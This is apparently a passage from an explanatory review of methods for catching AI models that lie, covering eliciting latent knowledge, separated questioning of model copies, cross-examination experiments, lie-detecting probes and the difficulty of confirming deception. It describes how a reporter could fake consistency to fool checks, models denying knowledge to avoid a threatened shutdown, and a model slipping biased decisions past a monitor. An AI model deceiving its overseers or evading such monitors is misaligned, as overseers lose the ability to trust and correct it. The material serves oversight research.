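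Their appendix sketches how it could work for the correlation check. The reporter starts from what a person would believe, predicts which correlations would look suspicious, and adjusts its answers to offset them. It might look *more* consistent than the direct translator, because people's expectations contain errors and honest answers will sometimes conflict with them. The researchers write that they have "very little idea" whether this defeats consistency checks in general.

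The computation needed to cheat is harder to estimate. To anticipate the suspicious correlations, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would reveal this but could take more computation than translating honestly. A much smaller model might find the same errors. Suppose a person's model of the vault has size N, the predictor has size 10¹²N, and a model of size 2N can detect the person's mistakes. Running the smaller model a million times would take about 500,000 times less computation than running the whole predictor once. Cheating would then take less computation than translating honestly, so training that favours fast reporters would favour cheating.

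A model only twice the size of a person's probably wouldn't be good enough, because it would miss any kind of tampering that only the full predictor can represent, and the correlations would then expose the reporter. But the reporter needs to offset only the correlations large enough for people to notice. Those probably come from people's biggest mistakes, which are the ones a slightly better model is most likely to correct. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may well give the direct translator a large computational advantage.

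The contest drew 197 proposals but didn't settle the matter. One group of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers helped another AI system with some task, on the theory that true answers carry useful information. But a bad reporter could also help by hiding a code in its answers to questions people can't check. The Alignment Research Center thought consistency requirements could make such a code much harder to compute. Those requirements don't constrain facts on which no other answer depends, however, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. An overseer can avoid asking about the moon, but whether somebody tampered with the camera may be just as unconstrained, since the video fits both answers.

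A monitor has more chances to catch a lie that affects the model's other claims. A lie about Tuesday's backup, for example, has to fit what the model says about disk space and the list of backups. But if a model falsely says that it considered a cheaper supplier before choosing the expensive one, it has to change almost nothing else it says.

In a formal reply, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an evaluator who gives correct feedback throughout training but would make mistakes in some other situation. It proves that if the training method doesn't favour some agents over others that perform equally well, it may produce one that reproduces the evaluator's judgements instead of an honest one. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will reproduce them. The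 first result doesn't rule out the hope in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, because a method that favours reporters needing less computation doesn't meet the result's condition. It also doesn't establish how often training would go wrong.

### Questioning the suspects separately

Detectives question suspects in separate rooms so that neither can fit their story to the other's. Computer scientists have formalized this idea using *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* with little computing power that a claim is true. Christiano and colleagues point out that a single prover can work out its most convincing answers using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If there are two provers who can't communicate, neither knows what the verifier has asked the other, so they need a story that holds up under every combination of questions.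 Finding a false story that does this generally can't be done even in exponential time, so the verifier can rely on their answers for a much broader class of problems.

For example, suppose two provers falsely claim that three colours are enough to colour a map of 20 countries and 40 borders so that neighbouring countries always differ. In each round, the verifier picks one of 60 tests at random. In 20 of them, it asks both provers for the colour of the same country, and the answers must match. In the other 40, it asks each prover about the country on one side of a border, and the answers must differ. If the provers match on every country, they are using a single colouring, which must fail at some border because no valid colouring exists. So whatever they agreed in advance, they will fail at least one of the 60 tests, and over 180 rounds the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching them.

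A lone prover who saw both halves of each question could name two different colours every time. With only 20 countries, the verifier could ask for the whole colouring instead. But the theory also covers problems whose full solution is too long to write down, and those need cleverer questions from the verifier.

A monitor can question copies of the monitored model separately by running them in different conversations. The copies have the same weights, so they are like provers who agreed on a strategy beforehand. The theory allows for such agreement, and in the map example two copies that always agree still get caught at a border. Separation only stops each copy from fitting its answers to the questions the other received.

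The map claim was logically false, so no consistent story could support it, but most lies could have been true. A model that falsely says "Tuesday's backup ran" can tell a consistent story in which it did. Two copies that both describe an ordinary Tuesday will agree. They are more likely to disagree about details they have to invent, such as why the list of backups has a gap. But honest copies also invent details when they don't know the answer, so a disagreement doesn't show that either copy meant to deceive.

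If copies of an agent share memory, questioning them separately doesn't keep their answers independent, because one copy can save its account of an event and another can read and repeat it. A checker should therefore give each copy the memory as it stood before the questioning, and prevent the copies from reading each other's new notes until all of them have answered. If the account was already in memory before the questioning, the copies' agreement is little better evidence than a single statement.

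### Cross-examining language models

*Cross-examination* of language models usually means that one model questions another over several turns and looks for contradictions. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, lists it with consistency checks among the methods that rely on a model's outward behaviour. The survey describes these methods as unable to capture how deception adapts over long interactions.

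*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to separated provers. A model picked an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answered some general questions about it. The researchers then copied the conversation into parallel threads and asked about a different object in each. The model should have answered "yes" in only one thread. Answering "no" in all of them contradicts its claim to have picked an object from the list, even though any single "no" could be true.

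None of the three models denied every object when the prompt gave them no reason to. When told that a "yes" would lose the game, they did so in at most 1.3% of games. When also told that losing meant immediate shutdown, Qwen3 235B did so in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. These are older models, and they may have treated the threat as part of the game. The format also required them to write down their chosen object at every turn, so someone reading the full output might have detected the lie without the parallel threads.

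The test detects only one kind of lie. A model that picked the apple but said "yes" only to the pear would pass, because an honest model also says "yes" exactly once.

A model can also avoid contradictions by not answering. *PICon* (2026), a method for interrogating models that play a persona, treats an evasive model's consistency as unmeasurable rather than high. The method's score is the harmonic mean of how often the model gives a substantive answer and how often it avoids contradicting itself. A model that answers one question in five and never contradicts itself would score 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or about 0.33. A monitor should likewise report both how many questions the model evaded and how many contradictions it found.

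The best evidence that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones comes from *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as losing a raise by admitting that a colleague had done the work. They then reworded the question, sampled the answer again, or added random noise to the model's activations. Recommendations to deceive switched to honesty much more often than the reverse. The researchers suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of the model's internal space.

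Some of this difference would appear even without such regions. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning. If every answer were a random draw with those odds, resampling would flip about 80% of the deceptive answers and 20% of the honest ones. Another of their tests is less open to this objection. They checked which option the model favoured after each sentence of its reasoning, using equal numbers of cases that switched to honesty and to deception. Runs of deceptive answers were still shorter than runs of honest ones.

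The study measured whether models recommend deception, not whether they can keep up a lie under questioning. It also found that deception was hard to predict from a model's reasoning. Given only the reasoning before the decision, another model correctly predicted 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, where guessing would get 50%.

### "Did you lie?"

A checker can also follow up a suspicious answer by asking the model whether it lied. The reply may be another lie, so most detectors instead look at the model's activations or token probabilities as it replies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a probe on activations at the "yes" or "no" that follows this question. They compared it with a probe on the original answer and with a method that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and examines the probabilities of the answers.

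They tested these detectors on models instructed or pressured to lie in a prompt, and on models they had trained to hide something. One trained model, for example, treated the user as a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender. The table gives the median *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50%.

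| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |
| Probe on the original reply | 85% | 52% |

In a comparison of 31 models, all of these detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. The drop on trained lies is more relevant to a model that acquires a hidden aim in training. For the "did you lie?" probe, training seems to have caused the drop, because the probe scored 85% when a prompt told a model to keep the same secret about gender.

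The French translations suggest that a contradiction monitor could also use indirect questions whose answers depend on the hidden belief, then compare the answers with the model's denial. On new questions of this kind, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the hidden belief about gender in 78% of cases, in their replies or in their written reasoning.

Probes can do much better. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a false statement, and trained probes that read several layers and many tokens at once. Most of the false statements contradicted something earlier in the same transcript, so the researchers could label them without knowing what any model believed. To score a new reply, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's output when they supplied the answer "Yes" with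 its output when they supplied "No".

In the hardest test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it, so the text alone couldn't show which was lying. The probe had a 99.5% chance of ranking a lie above an honest denial. With a threshold set in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If only one denial in 1,000 were a lie, about 97% of its alarms would be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes also work well in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective, probably because they were trained on more varied data and read a larger share of the activations.

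Adding a follow-up question doesn't help every detector. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the question "Did you respond truthfully?" greatly improved detection for Llama on one dataset, improved it slightly on another and had no effect on a third. For Qwen it made detection worse across the datasets.

A model's lies about what it knows are especially hard to detect. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Llama 3.3 70B wrote "I do not know the answer" 78 times when it did know and 112 times when it didn't. None of the researchers' six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models when cutoffs were set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each of the benchmark's datasets.

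The benchmark uses a consistency check to label these lies. It takes a model's belief to be what the model consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. A model contradicts itself if it answers a question correctly in one setting and denies knowing the answer in another. A monitor can detect this without a probe by testing the model on the same question in both settings.

### Why confirmed cases of deception are scarce

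A model that contradicts itself between two settings is not always lying, which makes any deception detector hard to evaluate. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. They describe three main difficulties and say that such problems affect follow-up questioning as well as probes.

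Deceptive behaviour may be only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without considering what they will believe, unlike a poker player who bluffs. In one experiment, a model learned to describe loan applicants of some nationalities more critically, which got biased decisions past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might simply have learned to write that way. To find out which, researchers have to change the situation, for example by changing what the other party believes, and see whether the model adapts.

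Ordinary chatbots have rarely deceived people unprompted, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage deception. A model that lies in such a scenario may be treating it as an instruction to play a liar.

A prompt can change what a model believes instead of making it lie. If a model says one thing normally and the opposite after a misleading prompt, both answers may be sincere. A contradiction monitor can't distinguish this from lying by the contradiction alone, because the answers conflict in either case.

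Training models to lie, as Cooney and colleagues did, gives researchers more control but doesn't remove the problem. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may produce the words without treating them as false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They checked their own models by looking for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning. A judge that read this reasoning scored 82% on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

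They describe this as a kind of circularity. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that some method has exposed. A detector's score on such a set is weak evidence of how well it would catch a lie that leaves no trace in the model's reasoning and is consistent with everything else the model says.
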